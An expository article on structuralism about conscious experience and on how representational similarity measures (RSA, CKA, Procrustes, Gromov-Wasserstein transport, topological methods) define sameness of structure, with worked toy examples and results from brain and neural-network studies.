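# When do two systems share a structure of experience? Similarity measures and criteria of sameness

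## What does it mean to say that two systems share a structure of experience?

In the philosophy of mind and the science of consciousness, structuralism about experience is the view that an experience, such as seeing red or smelling mint, has its particular character wholly or partly because of its relations to other experiences, above all relations of similarity and difference. If structuralism is right, finding out whether two people, or a person and an animal or a machine, have the same experience requires comparing the whole patterns of relations among their experiences. That comparison requires a criterion for when two patterns are the same.

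The more familiar question is whether red looks the same to two people who both call tomatoes red and sort paint samples in the same way. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) uses the term "intrinsicalists" for philosophers who think this question has a factual answer, because the experience of red has a property of its own, a "quale", that does not depend on any other experience. Finding the answer would require comparing one person's quale directly with another's, and nobody has a method for that. Structuralists ask instead whether red is related to orange for you as it is for me, and we can start collecting answers to that question. For example, people find red more like orange than like green, and the smell of parmesan more like vomit than like mint.

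The philosopher Austen Clark defines each colour entirely by its relations to the others. Orange, for him, is whatever lies equally close to red and to yellow, opposite turquoise, and so on through the rest of the colours. Fink and colleagues draw a consequence they call phenomenal holism ("phenomenal" meaning "to do with what an experience is like"), which is that the whole arrangement fixes each of its members. On this view, all the colours experienced by a person with red–green colour blindness, even blue, differ from other people's because they belong to a different arrangement. A structuralist therefore cannot compare two systems' experiences of red without also comparing their experiences of the other colours.

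### From ratings to a quality space

A quality space arranges experiences so that those that feel more similar are closer together. The hue circle taught in art classes is a simple example. Clark and another philosopher, David Rosenthal, each devised a procedure for building such spaces, and Kleiner (2024) describes both in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*.

Clark begins with a set of stimuli, say coloured chips, and asks the subject which chips look different from which. He assigns two chips to one quality only if the subject cannot tell them apart and both look different from exactly the same other chips. The second condition is needed because a chip may look just like its neighbour, and that neighbour just like the next, while the two outer chips visibly differ. Clark then asks the subject which of two qualities is more like a third, and uses the answers to rank pairs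 of qualities by similarity. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure, places the qualities as points in a space so that the distances between them reproduce this ranking.

Rosenthal's method requires only that the subject can tell stimuli apart. The experimenter varies a stimulus until the subject just notices a difference, and the range of stimuli short of that point counts as one quality. The distance between two qualities is the smallest number of these ranges one must pass through to get from one to the other.

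Kleiner objects that both spaces contain structure that does not come from the subject's experience. Clark's subject supplied an order, and the scaling added exact distances and infinitely many in-between points that match no quality anyone tested. Rosenthal's distances depend on what the experimenter treats as a continuous change in the stimulus, and people do not experience two colours as being a certain number of steps apart. Someone who compares the exact distances in two quality spaces may therefore be comparing by-products of the method.

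Many researchers work with the table of dissimilarities and treat any map as an optional extra. A dissimilarity matrix gives, for one system, the dissimilarity of every pair of items in some set of stimuli (the condition set). As Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), describe, experimenters can fill it in by asking for direct ratings, by having people pick the odd one out of three, or by letting them arrange items so that similar ones lie together. Suppose that someone rates four colours from 0 (no difference) to 10. The numbers here are invented:

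| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Orange** | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| **Green** | 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| **Blue** | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal holds zeros because no colour differs from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper, assuming red differs from orange as much as orange differs from red. Four colours therefore give six separate numbers, and *n* stimuli give *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The six numbers measure only how much the colours differ from each other, so they don't describe how red looks.

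One can make the same kind of table for a brain region. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron's activity as one coordinate, so that the region's response to a colour is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. The distance between the points for red and orange goes into the red–orange cell. The pattern of all these distances is the region's representational geometry, and one can find the geometry of an artificial neural network's units in the same way. There is no obvious way to pair the neurons of one brain with those of another, let alone with the units of a program, but two tables for the same four colours have the same rows and columns, so one can compare them cell by cell. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, turned this into a general method for relating brain recordings,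 behaviour and computational models.

### Likeness between relations

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called the idea behind such comparisons second-order isomorphism. Two things are alike in the first-order way when they share a property, as a paint chip and a painted wall share a colour. They are alike in the second-order way when the relations within one correspond to the relations within the other. Fink and colleagues give the example of a weather map, on which the spacing of the lines corresponds to differences in air pressure, although the map itself does not have those pressures. Similarly, no neuron has to turn orange for the brain's responses to correspond to colours in the second-order way. The response to orange only has to be more similar to the response to red than to the response to blue.

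The mathematics is short. A structure is a set of items together with relations among them. "Red is more like orange than like green", for instance, states a relation among three items. Take a mapping *h* that assigns to each item of one structure an item of another. It is a homomorphism if, whenever a relation *R* holds in the first structure, the corresponding relation *S* holds in the second:

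*R*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) ⇒ *S*(*h*(*a*₁), …, *h*(*a*ₖ)).

If *h* also pairs the items one to one, with none left over on either side, and preserves the relations in both directions, it is an isomorphism. Two isomorphic structures are indistinguishable as far as those relations go.

### The structural constraint

Fink and colleagues apply this idea to the search for the neural correlate of an experience, the least brain activity that suffices for it. Researchers find many regions whose activity correlates with an experience, but some of that activity only precedes the experience or follows from it. To filter out such activity, Fink and colleagues propose the structural similarity constraint, which requires the neural substrate of a type of experience to share the structure of the family of experiences to which that type belongs. The constraint rules out any region without that structure, however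 strongly its activity correlates with the experience.

Fink and colleagues' worked example is a brain-imaging experiment that Brouwer and Heeger published in 2009. Subjects saw eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a hue circle. In V4, an area some way up the visual pathway, the responses formed a closed ring like the hue circle. In V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, they did not, although a decoding program could identify the colour even better from V1 than from V4. A region can evidently carry information about colour without carrying the structure of colour experience. Fink and colleagues therefore favour V4, but they grant that its match is imperfect and merely better than that of the other areas, as measured with this imaging method and colour space.

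They expect a many-to-one mapping from neural states to experiences, so they do not require an isomorphism. Different neural states can presumably underlie the same experience, since people go on seeing colours as before after some neurons have died. Kleiner would instead map experiences into the brain. He argues that much of what goes on in a brain has no bearing on experience, and that if a mapping from the brain may skip any neural states and relations that do not fit, some such mapping always exists, so requiring one rules nothing out.

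He also doubts that anyone has justified assuming a structure-preserving mapping. The code of a computer game determines the scene on the screen, but nothing in the code is laid out like the scene. Perhaps the brain determines experience in a similar way, and if so, a search for matching geometries would miss the connection. The V4 result does not answer this doubt, because we can treat the ring in V4 as a sign of where colour experience has its basis only if we already assume such a mapping.

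### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

The constraint concerns one brain and its own experiences. When people compare two systems, they conflate three claims about sameness of structure that differ greatly in strength.

One view is that two systems must share a structure to have the same experience. Holism leads to this view. How much of the structure must match depends on which of two views distinguished by Fleming and Shea is right. On what they call the whole-structure view, the full range of experiences a subject could have affects what each one is like. An animal that could see only a single flash of light would not see it as any particular colour, and a difference between two people's greens would make their reds differ too. On the more modest "instantiated relations" view, only relations among experiences the subject is actually having affect what those experiences are like. Two people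 could then experience green differently and still have the same experience of red next to orange.

A much bolder claim is that sameness of structure is sufficient for sameness of experience. The table above shows a difficulty with this claim. Swapping red with orange and green with blue leaves every number in place, so the six ratings cannot be used to tell red from orange. Such a rearrangement is called an automorphism, and Kleiner points out that a structure can single out each of its members only if it has no automorphism other than the trivial one, which leaves everything in place. Adding more colours may break the symmetry, since the best available models of human colour space are quite asymmetrical.

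Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, doubts that adding more structure to a description would ever be enough to capture what an experience is like. He cites Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could learn every structural fact about seeing roses and still not know what it is like. Chalmers also suggests that a purely structural description of a visual experience might fit an arrangement of sounds equally well. A committed structuralist replies that sounds and colours must differ somewhere in their structure, and that once Mary knows all of the structure, she has nothing left to learn.

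Researchers can also treat structure only as evidence. A match then gives some reason to think that two experiences are alike, or helps to locate their basis in the brain, whether or not structure makes them what they are. Fleming and Shea observe that the argument from colour structure to V4 works even if the similarities among colours are a contingent fact about them. Chalmers rejects structuralism as a theory of what experience is, but he still wants the science of consciousness to centre on its structural properties. So researchers can use every method in this field and reject the sufficiency claim, as long as they don't infer from a match alone that two experiences are identical.

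None of these claims settles whether a system is conscious. Each is about how alike two systems' experiences are, and assumes that both systems have them. Researchers can compute a dissimilarity matrix from the contrast of a set of photographs alone, though nobody thinks photographs have experiences.

### Judgements, representations and experiences

Researchers have to infer the structure of experience from judgements or internal responses, because no instrument records it directly. Either inference requires an assumption.

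Researchers who use similarity judgements to study experience assume that people answer from how things look to them, but people can also answer from what they know. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that similarity judgements of photographs of natural scenes closely resembled judgements of sentences describing them. The sentence judgements also predicted brain responses in other people who looked at the scenes, even when the judges had not yet seen the pictures. Reading a caption is hardly the same experience as seeing a landscape, so matching judgements do not guarantee matching experiences. This is probably less of a problem with plain colour patches, though a person can know that orange lies between red and yellow without looking at anything.

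Comparisons based on internal responses assume that distances between responses in a specified part of the system follow felt similarity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a case in which responses and judgements differ. In the human inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, responses to pictures of objects separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. People's judgements made the same divisions, but also separated humans from other animals and man-made things from natural ones. The judges may have drawn on knowledge that was no part of what they saw, or this area may leave out some of what they saw. We can't tell which from the responses and judgements alone. Comparing a person's ratings with a network's internal distances requires assuming that both follow felt similarity.

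### Which relations, and how well preserved

Comparing two structures requires choosing which relations count. Felt similarity, discriminability and distance between neural responses are all candidates, but the choice must be constrained. Fink and colleagues admit that if we considered only how many experiences a system can tell apart, we might find a match in any area of the brain. Chalmers raises the general form of this worry, known as Newman's problem. If any function may serve as a dimension of experience, some set of dimensions will make almost any collection of states fit a given description. Kleiner adds that both structures must be specified in advance, since a researcher who may define one to suit the other will always find a structure-preserving mapping between them.

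The other choice is what counts as preserving the relations. Suppose a second person rates the same four colours and gives 1 for red–orange, 2 for green–blue, 5 for red–blue and for orange–green, and 6 for red–green and for orange–blue. All six numbers differ from those in the table, and no single factor converts one set into the other, but the order of the pairs from most alike to least alike is the same. These two people therefore share a structure if sameness requires only equal order, but not if it requires equal distances.

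## How do the main similarity measures work, and what does each ignore?

Choosing a similarity measure also means deciding what counts as preserving the relations, because the formula determines which differences between two systems affect the score. Researchers describe what a measure ignores by listing its invariances, the transformations that leave the score unchanged. For example, if doubling every distance in one system doesn't change the score, the measure treats that system and its doubled copy as the same.

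Four items on a line are enough to show how the main measures differ. Call the items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and imagine three systems that respond to each item with a single number, such as the firing rate of one neuron:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **System B** | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 100 |
| **System C** | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

System B keeps A's order but puts *d* very far from everything else. System C uses A's four positions with the labels reversed, so *a* sits where A has *d* and *b* sits where A has *c*.

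Real systems have many neurons or units, so the formulas below use tables of responses. *X* is one system's table, with a row for each of *n* items and a column for each of its *p* neurons. *Y* is the other system's table for the same *n* items, with *q* columns. In the example *n* is 4, and *p* and *q* are both 1.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns each system into a dissimilarity matrix and then correlates the two matrices. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, write it as

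RSA(*X*, *Y*) = ρ(*D*, *D*′), where *D*ᵢⱼ = *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the first system's response to item *i*, *d* is a measure of distance between two responses, *D* is the resulting matrix, and *D*′ is the other system's matrix. The correlation uses only the *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cells above the diagonal. The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank before correlating. If no two numbers are equal, ρ = 1 − 6Σδ²/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two systems.

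With plain differences as distances, the six pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | *ab* | *bc* | *ac* | *cd* | *bd* | *ad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **System B** | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.9 | 99 | 100 |
| **System C** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The rows for A and B both rise from left to right, so every δ is 0 and the score is a perfect 1, even though *d* is fourteen times as far from *a* in B as in A. For A and C, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so the score is 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26.

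RSA leaves two choices to the analyst. One is which correlation to use. Spearman's correlation suits comparisons between scales that have nothing in common, such as ratings out of ten and firing rates, because it does not assume that they are linearly related. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the distances, and it gives A and B a score of 0.87 instead of 1.

The other choice, the distance *d*, has a less obvious effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used one minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns. In their survey of such measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that RSA in this form is not invariant to rotation. For example, the responses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) across three neurons have a correlation of −0.5. Rotating both by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two neurons leaves the straight-line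 (Euclidean) distance between them unchanged, but their correlation becomes 0. This happens because Pearson's correlation subtracts each response's average over the neurons, and the rotation changes that average. So two studies that both report "RSA" may have used different criteria of sameness.

RSA requires only the two matrices, so researchers can apply it directly to a person's similarity ratings, which are not computed from a table *X*.

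### Linear centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare artificial networks. CKA starts from the inner products of responses to pairs of items. An inner product multiplies two responses neuron by neuron and adds up the results, so it is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both items.

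The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron's responses average zero over the items. Next one builds *K* = *XX*ᵀ, an *n*-by-*n* matrix whose cell *K*ᵢⱼ holds the inner product of the responses to items *i* and *j*, and the corresponding matrix *L* = *YY*ᵀ for the other system. The score is the overlap of the two matrices, divided by a term that makes identical matrices score 1:

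CKA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖². The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and each entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* is the inner product of a neuron in one system with a neuron in the other. When each system has a single neuron, CKA is therefore the squared Pearson correlation between the two sets of positions.

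After centring, system A's values are −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25, and system B's are −25.775, −24.775, −23.675 and 74.225. Their inner product is 423.775, and their sums of squares are 28.75 and about 7,348. So CKA is 423.775² / (28.75 × 7,348), or about 0.85. It is below 1 because of the sizes of the gaps, which rank-based RSA discards.

For A and C, CKA is about 0.71, far above RSA's 0.26. Items *a* and *d* are at opposite ends of the line in both systems, and they contribute most to the inner products. It doesn't matter which of them is at the top, because squaring removes the sign.

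The analyst can replace the inner product with another similarity function, or "kernel". One common alternative emphasises short distances over long ones, and a width setting controls how strongly. Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results to the inner product in most of their experiments.

A larger practical difficulty is that CKA is above zero even for chance similarity. Its average over all 24 ways of assigning the four labels to C's positions is exactly one third, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items, so two wide networks can seem alike simply because they are wide. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, find a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and treat everything below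 it as zero. RSA with an ordinary correlation coefficient averages zero over such shuffles, because the coefficient subtracts the mean of each matrix.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes methods lay one system's points over the other's and measure the misfit that remains. After centring both tables, one looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings *X* as close as possible to *Y*:

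*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖ = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗).

The expression on the right gives the answer directly, without a search over rotations. Its last term, with the star, is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, which measure how strongly the two systems vary together along matched pairs of directions. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, so CKA depends more heavily on the few directions in which the systems share the most variation.

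The raw distance between A and B is about 80.8, mostly because B covers a longer stretch of line. To remove such differences in scale, analysts usually divide each centred table by its norm, so that ‖*X*‖ and ‖*Y*‖ both equal 1. The formula then reduces to √(2 − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗). For A and B this is √(2 − 2 × 0.922), or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 means a perfect fit and √2, about 1.41, means the systems have no variation in common. Without this step the distance has no upper limit. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, argue that if such unbounded scores are much the same for every pair of models, we can't tell whether the models are all similar or all different.

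The distance between A and C is about 0.56, and the best fit flips the line over. Allowing rotations but not reflections would give a distance of 1.92, because the only rotation on a line leaves every point in place. Adding an empty second dimension would make the two distances equal, because a half-turn in a plane also flips a line.

If the systems have different numbers of neurons, the analyst must first give the tables the same number of columns. Padding the narrower table with zeros preserves all distances. Principal component analysis reduces the tables to their main directions of variation and discards the rest. Khaous and Wisniewski observe that the definition does not specify how many directions to keep. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, kept 100 when they compared regions of the mouse brain.

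They also generalise the measure. Restricting *Q* to reorderings of the neurons gives a much stricter criterion, on which two systems match only if their neurons pair off one to one. A setting α can instead relax the criterion. At α = 1 the measure is ordinary Procrustes, and at α = 0 it first equalises the variation in all directions, so that stretching a system along one axis no longer counts as a difference. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) reports all its shape distances at α = 0, with 100 dimensions, so its distances ignore such stretching, unlike ordinary Procrustes distances.

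Procrustes methods also need coordinates, which similarity ratings do not supply. A researcher must first fit coordinates to the ratings, and Kleiner objects that the exact distances in such a map may be by-products of the fitting. CKA has a milder version of this problem. It needs inner products, which a researcher can recover from a table of distances only if the distances behave like straight-line distances in some space.

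### Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport

RSA, CKA and Procrustes are all labelled, or supervised, comparisons, which pair item *a* in one system with item *a* in the other because both are responses to the same stimulus. Such a pairing is not always available. Language models, for example, may split the same text into different numbers of pieces, so the rows of their tables do not line up. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the final piece of each text. Structuralists have a deeper reason to do without labels, because they may want to find out whether your experience of red corresponds to mine or to some other colour in my quality space, and a labelled comparison fixes the answer in advance. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, which presents software for label-free comparison, gives this limitation of supervised methods as one of its motives.

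Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWOT) looks for the correspondence using only the distances within each system. It represents a matching as a table Γ, the transport plan, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* in one system that goes to item *k* in the other. If all items count equally, each row and each column of Γ adds up to 1/*n*. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is

GW = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

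Suppose the plan sends *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*. If the distance between *i* and *j* in the first system differs from the distance between *k* and *l* in the second, the plan incurs a penalty equal to the square of the difference. The best plan has the smallest total penalty. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) states that, under mild assumptions, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0 if and only if the two structures are isometric, meaning that some matching keeps every distance equal.

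A and C have such a matching, which pairs *a* in A with *d* in C, *b* with *c*, *c* with *b*, and *d* with *a*, so their Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0. No matching between A and B keeps all distances equal. Their raw Gromov-Wasserstein distance is about 3,265, nearly all of it due to the difference in scale. Dividing each matrix by its largest entry reduces it to about 0.055.

GWOT produces both this distance and the plan, from which one can compute the matching rate, the share of items paired with the same stimulus in the other system. The distance and the matching rate can conflict. For A and B the matching rate is 100 per cent although the distance is not 0, because the best plan still pairs *a* with *a*, *b* with *b*, and so on. For A and C both the distance and the matching rate are 0. Researchers who report that two systems "align" under GWOT should therefore say whether they mean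 a small distance or a high matching rate.

The number of possible matchings grows very quickly with the number of items, and no known method is both fast and certain to find the best plan in every case. Practical algorithms start with some plan and improve it until small changes no longer help, so they may stop at a local minimum instead of the best plan. This can happen with only four items. If a search for the best plan between A and C starts by pairing each item with the one that has the same label, the penalty is 4.5, and every small shift of weight away from that plan increases it. The search therefore stops there and misses the plan with penalty 0.

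Houry and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale by matching points on the surface of a human figure in one pose to points on a figure in another. From 500 random starting points they reached 25 different local minima, most of which swapped body parts, such as left limbs for right. More starting points led to the correct matching than to any other, and 82 per cent led to one of the eight best solutions. Near-symmetries in a structure evidently create rival matchings. When a set of colours has an exact symmetry, distances cannot tell the resulting matchings apart.

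To make the search easier, researchers usually subtract a term ε*H*(Γ) from the sum. *H*(Γ) is the entropy of the plan, which is high when each item's weight is spread over many partners, and ε sets how strongly the search favours such plans. The term also introduces a bias. Houry and colleagues note that when ε is above 0, a system's distance from itself is no longer 0.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), which compares the colour judgements of people and language models, tries many values of ε and many random starting plans to deal with local minima, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee the best solution. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports trying 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.001 and keeping the plan with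 the smallest distance, calculated without the entropy term. This is sensible because it judges every plan by the original criterion. Still, if a GWOT study finds no correspondence, it may be because the search failed.

### Neighbourhoods and topology

Some measures discard most of the distances. Mutual nearest neighbours, a labelled measure, uses only which items are close to which. The score is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, A and B score 1, because in both systems the nearest neighbour of *a* is *b*, of *b* is *a*, of *c* is *b* and of *d* is *c*. Only *a* and *d* have the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so A and C score 0.5.

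Gröger and colleagues prove that the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is one third here. Unlike CKA's baseline, it does not depend on the number of neurons. The analyst has to choose *k*. Two systems may also match on immediate neighbours while their clusters of neighbours are laid out completely differently.

Persistent homology, a technique from topology, keeps even less information. It links every two items whose distance is below a threshold, and raises that threshold from zero. As the threshold rises, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The technique records the threshold at which each of these events happens. In A, pieces merge at 1, 2 and 4, and no loop forms. C gives the same record because the technique ignores labels. In B, pieces merge at 1, 1.1 and 97.9. Hues arranged in a circle would produce a loop that lasts over a wide range of thresholds.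 A long-lasting loop is a better sign of real structure than one that vanishes at once.

The Geometry Score, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, compares two systems using such records. For each system, it computes the share of the threshold range over which there are no loops, one loop, two loops and so on, then adds up the squared differences between the two systems' shares. Two systems with one loop each can get a perfect score even if completely different stimuli make up the loops.

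Topological RSA lies between this and ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte developed it in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) to compare the topology of representations while keeping the labels. According to *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), comparing distances already abstracts from what individual neurons do, and replacing the distances with a graph of which items are neighbours abstracts one step further. Suppose we link the closest third of all pairs. In A and B this links *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, leaving *d* unlinked. In C it links *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*, leaving *a* unlinked. The graphs of A and C have the same shape, but a labelled comparison counts them as different.

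### What each measure counts as the same

Here are the scores for the running example side by side:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, largest distance set to 1 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |

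All the labelled measures put B closer to A than C is, while GWOT puts C closer. They disagree because each defines "the same" differently, so the question of whether A shares a structure with B or with C is not definite until a criterion is chosen. For rank-based RSA, two systems are the same if they rank all pairs of stimuli by similarity in the same order. For Procrustes after scaling, they are the same if the distances between stimuli in one system are proportional to the corresponding distances in the other. For GWOT, they are the same if the distances are equal under some pairing of the items.

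The invariances of each measure make this explicit. "Rotation" in the table includes reflection, and "monotone distortion" means any change to the distances that keeps their order:

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Monotone distortion of distances | Relabelling of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
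| RSA, correlation distance, Spearman | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Procrustes, centred, unit norm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GWOT, no entropy term | Yes | Only if distances are rescaled first | No | No | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Persistent homology | Yes | Only if thresholds are rescaled | No | Order of events only | Yes |
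| Topological RSA, linking a fixed share of pairs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Every measure in the table ignores how the neurons are numbered, which is arbitrary. Only GWOT and persistent homology also ignore which stimulus is which.

Canonical correlation analysis is the only measure in the table that ignores every invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Some neural network researchers think a measure should ignore these maps, because the next layer of a network can undo them, so the network as a whole could work just as before. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, if a system has at least as many neurons as there are items, and its responses to the items are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn any arrangement of the items into any other, so the measure gives every such system the same score. Second,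 they found that networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree about which directions carry the most variation, and the measure ignores that agreement.

Structuralists have a more direct objection, since stretching can reverse judgements of similarity. If three items are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is closer to the second than to the third. Stretching the horizontal axis threefold moves the second to (3, 0), so the first is now closer to the third. A structuralist who thinks that relative similarity helps to fix the character of an experience can't count the two arrangements as the same.

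Two measures can have the same invariances and still give different results. Linear CKA and scaled Procrustes have identical rows in the table and give perfect scores to the same pairs of systems, but they score imperfect matches differently and can rank the same real networks in different orders. Williams and colleagues point out that the more freedom a measure has in aligning two systems, the more items it needs, because a flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Khaous and Wisniewski stress that no invariance affects the choice of items, because the researcher chooses them before there is any matrix to compare.

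### Which measures are true metrics

In mathematics, a metric is a measure of distance that meets three conditions. The distance between two systems is 0 exactly when they are equivalent, it is the same in both directions, and the distance from *X* to *Z* is never more than the distance from *X* to *Y* plus the distance from *Y* to *Z* (the triangle inequality). Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance meets all three. The usual ways of turning RSA and CKA scores into distances can violate the triangle inequality.

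The example contains a violation of the triangle inequality. If we take one minus CKA as the distance, A is 0.15 from B and 0.29 from C, which add up to 0.44, but B is 0.63 from C. With scaled Procrustes, A is 0.39 from B and 0.56 from C, which add up to 0.95, and B is only 0.89 from C, so the inequality holds.

Such violations also occur in real data, at rates that vary between datasets. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain by their responses to a film clip. With rank-based RSA, they found violations involving 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. With a distance based on canonical correlation, violations involved 17 pairs in the mouse data and about a tenth of the pairs they sampled from a large collection of artificial networks. CKA and canonical correlation scores both behave like the cosine of an angle, and the angle itself is a metric, so a simple repair is to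 use the angle as the distance. The repair can change how systems are grouped. When Williams and colleagues grouped the mouse regions using the canonical-correlation distance before and after the repair, the two family trees were only about 85 per cent similar.

The square root of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is also a metric, as long as the analyst leaves out the entropy term and both input matrices obey the triangle inequality, which human dissimilarity ratings may violate.

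Comparing two people's experiences through an intermediary relies on the triangle inequality. If your colour space and mine are each within 0.2 of a standard observer's, a true metric guarantees that they are within 0.4 of each other. One minus CKA doesn't guarantee this, so we would have to compare our two colour spaces directly.

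## When do the measures disagree, and what does that show?

Similarity measures disagree about real networks and brain recordings, as they do about four items on a line. Some disagreements arise because the measures have different invariances. Canonical correlation analysis ignores stretching but Procrustes distance does not, so choosing between them means taking a view on what sameness of structure is. Two measures with the same invariances can still disagree, because they can penalise the same imperfection differently depending on how much a system's responses vary in the direction where it occurs. With few items or many neurons, a measure can also give a high score to systems that have nothing in common. If two measures disagree about two people's colour experience, a structuralist needs to know why, because only a difference in invariances is a disagreement about the criterion itself.

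### Networks with known differences

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity measures give a large distance when a change to a network affects what it can do, and a small distance when it doesn't. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives some correlations more weight than others. Many of their networks were versions of BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

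Two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be similar. But under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4 of the same network. Procrustes distance placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers of the same network only when those layers were four or five steps apart.

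CKA did badly on a different test. Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, its separate directions of variation, starting with those along which responses varied least. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent. They counted the damage as detectable by a measure once its distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded its distance between the two copies of BERT. In the last layer, projection-weighted CCA reached this point after they had deleted about 55 per cent of the components, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 75 per cent. Procrustes reached it at about 85 per cent, with accuracy down to 70 per cent. CKA reached it only at 97 per cent, with accuracy down to 63 per cent.

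To make the comparison more systematic, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate network or layer in each group as a reference. They then checked whether those further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. These are some of the rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
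| Deleted components and random start | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random start of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

No measure is best in every row, though Procrustes is always close to the best. The third row also complicates the test with the two copies of BERT. Networks that differed only in their random start differed greatly in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences, and all three distances partly predicted these differences. Some of the sensitivity to random starts that had looked like a fault therefore reflected real differences in function.

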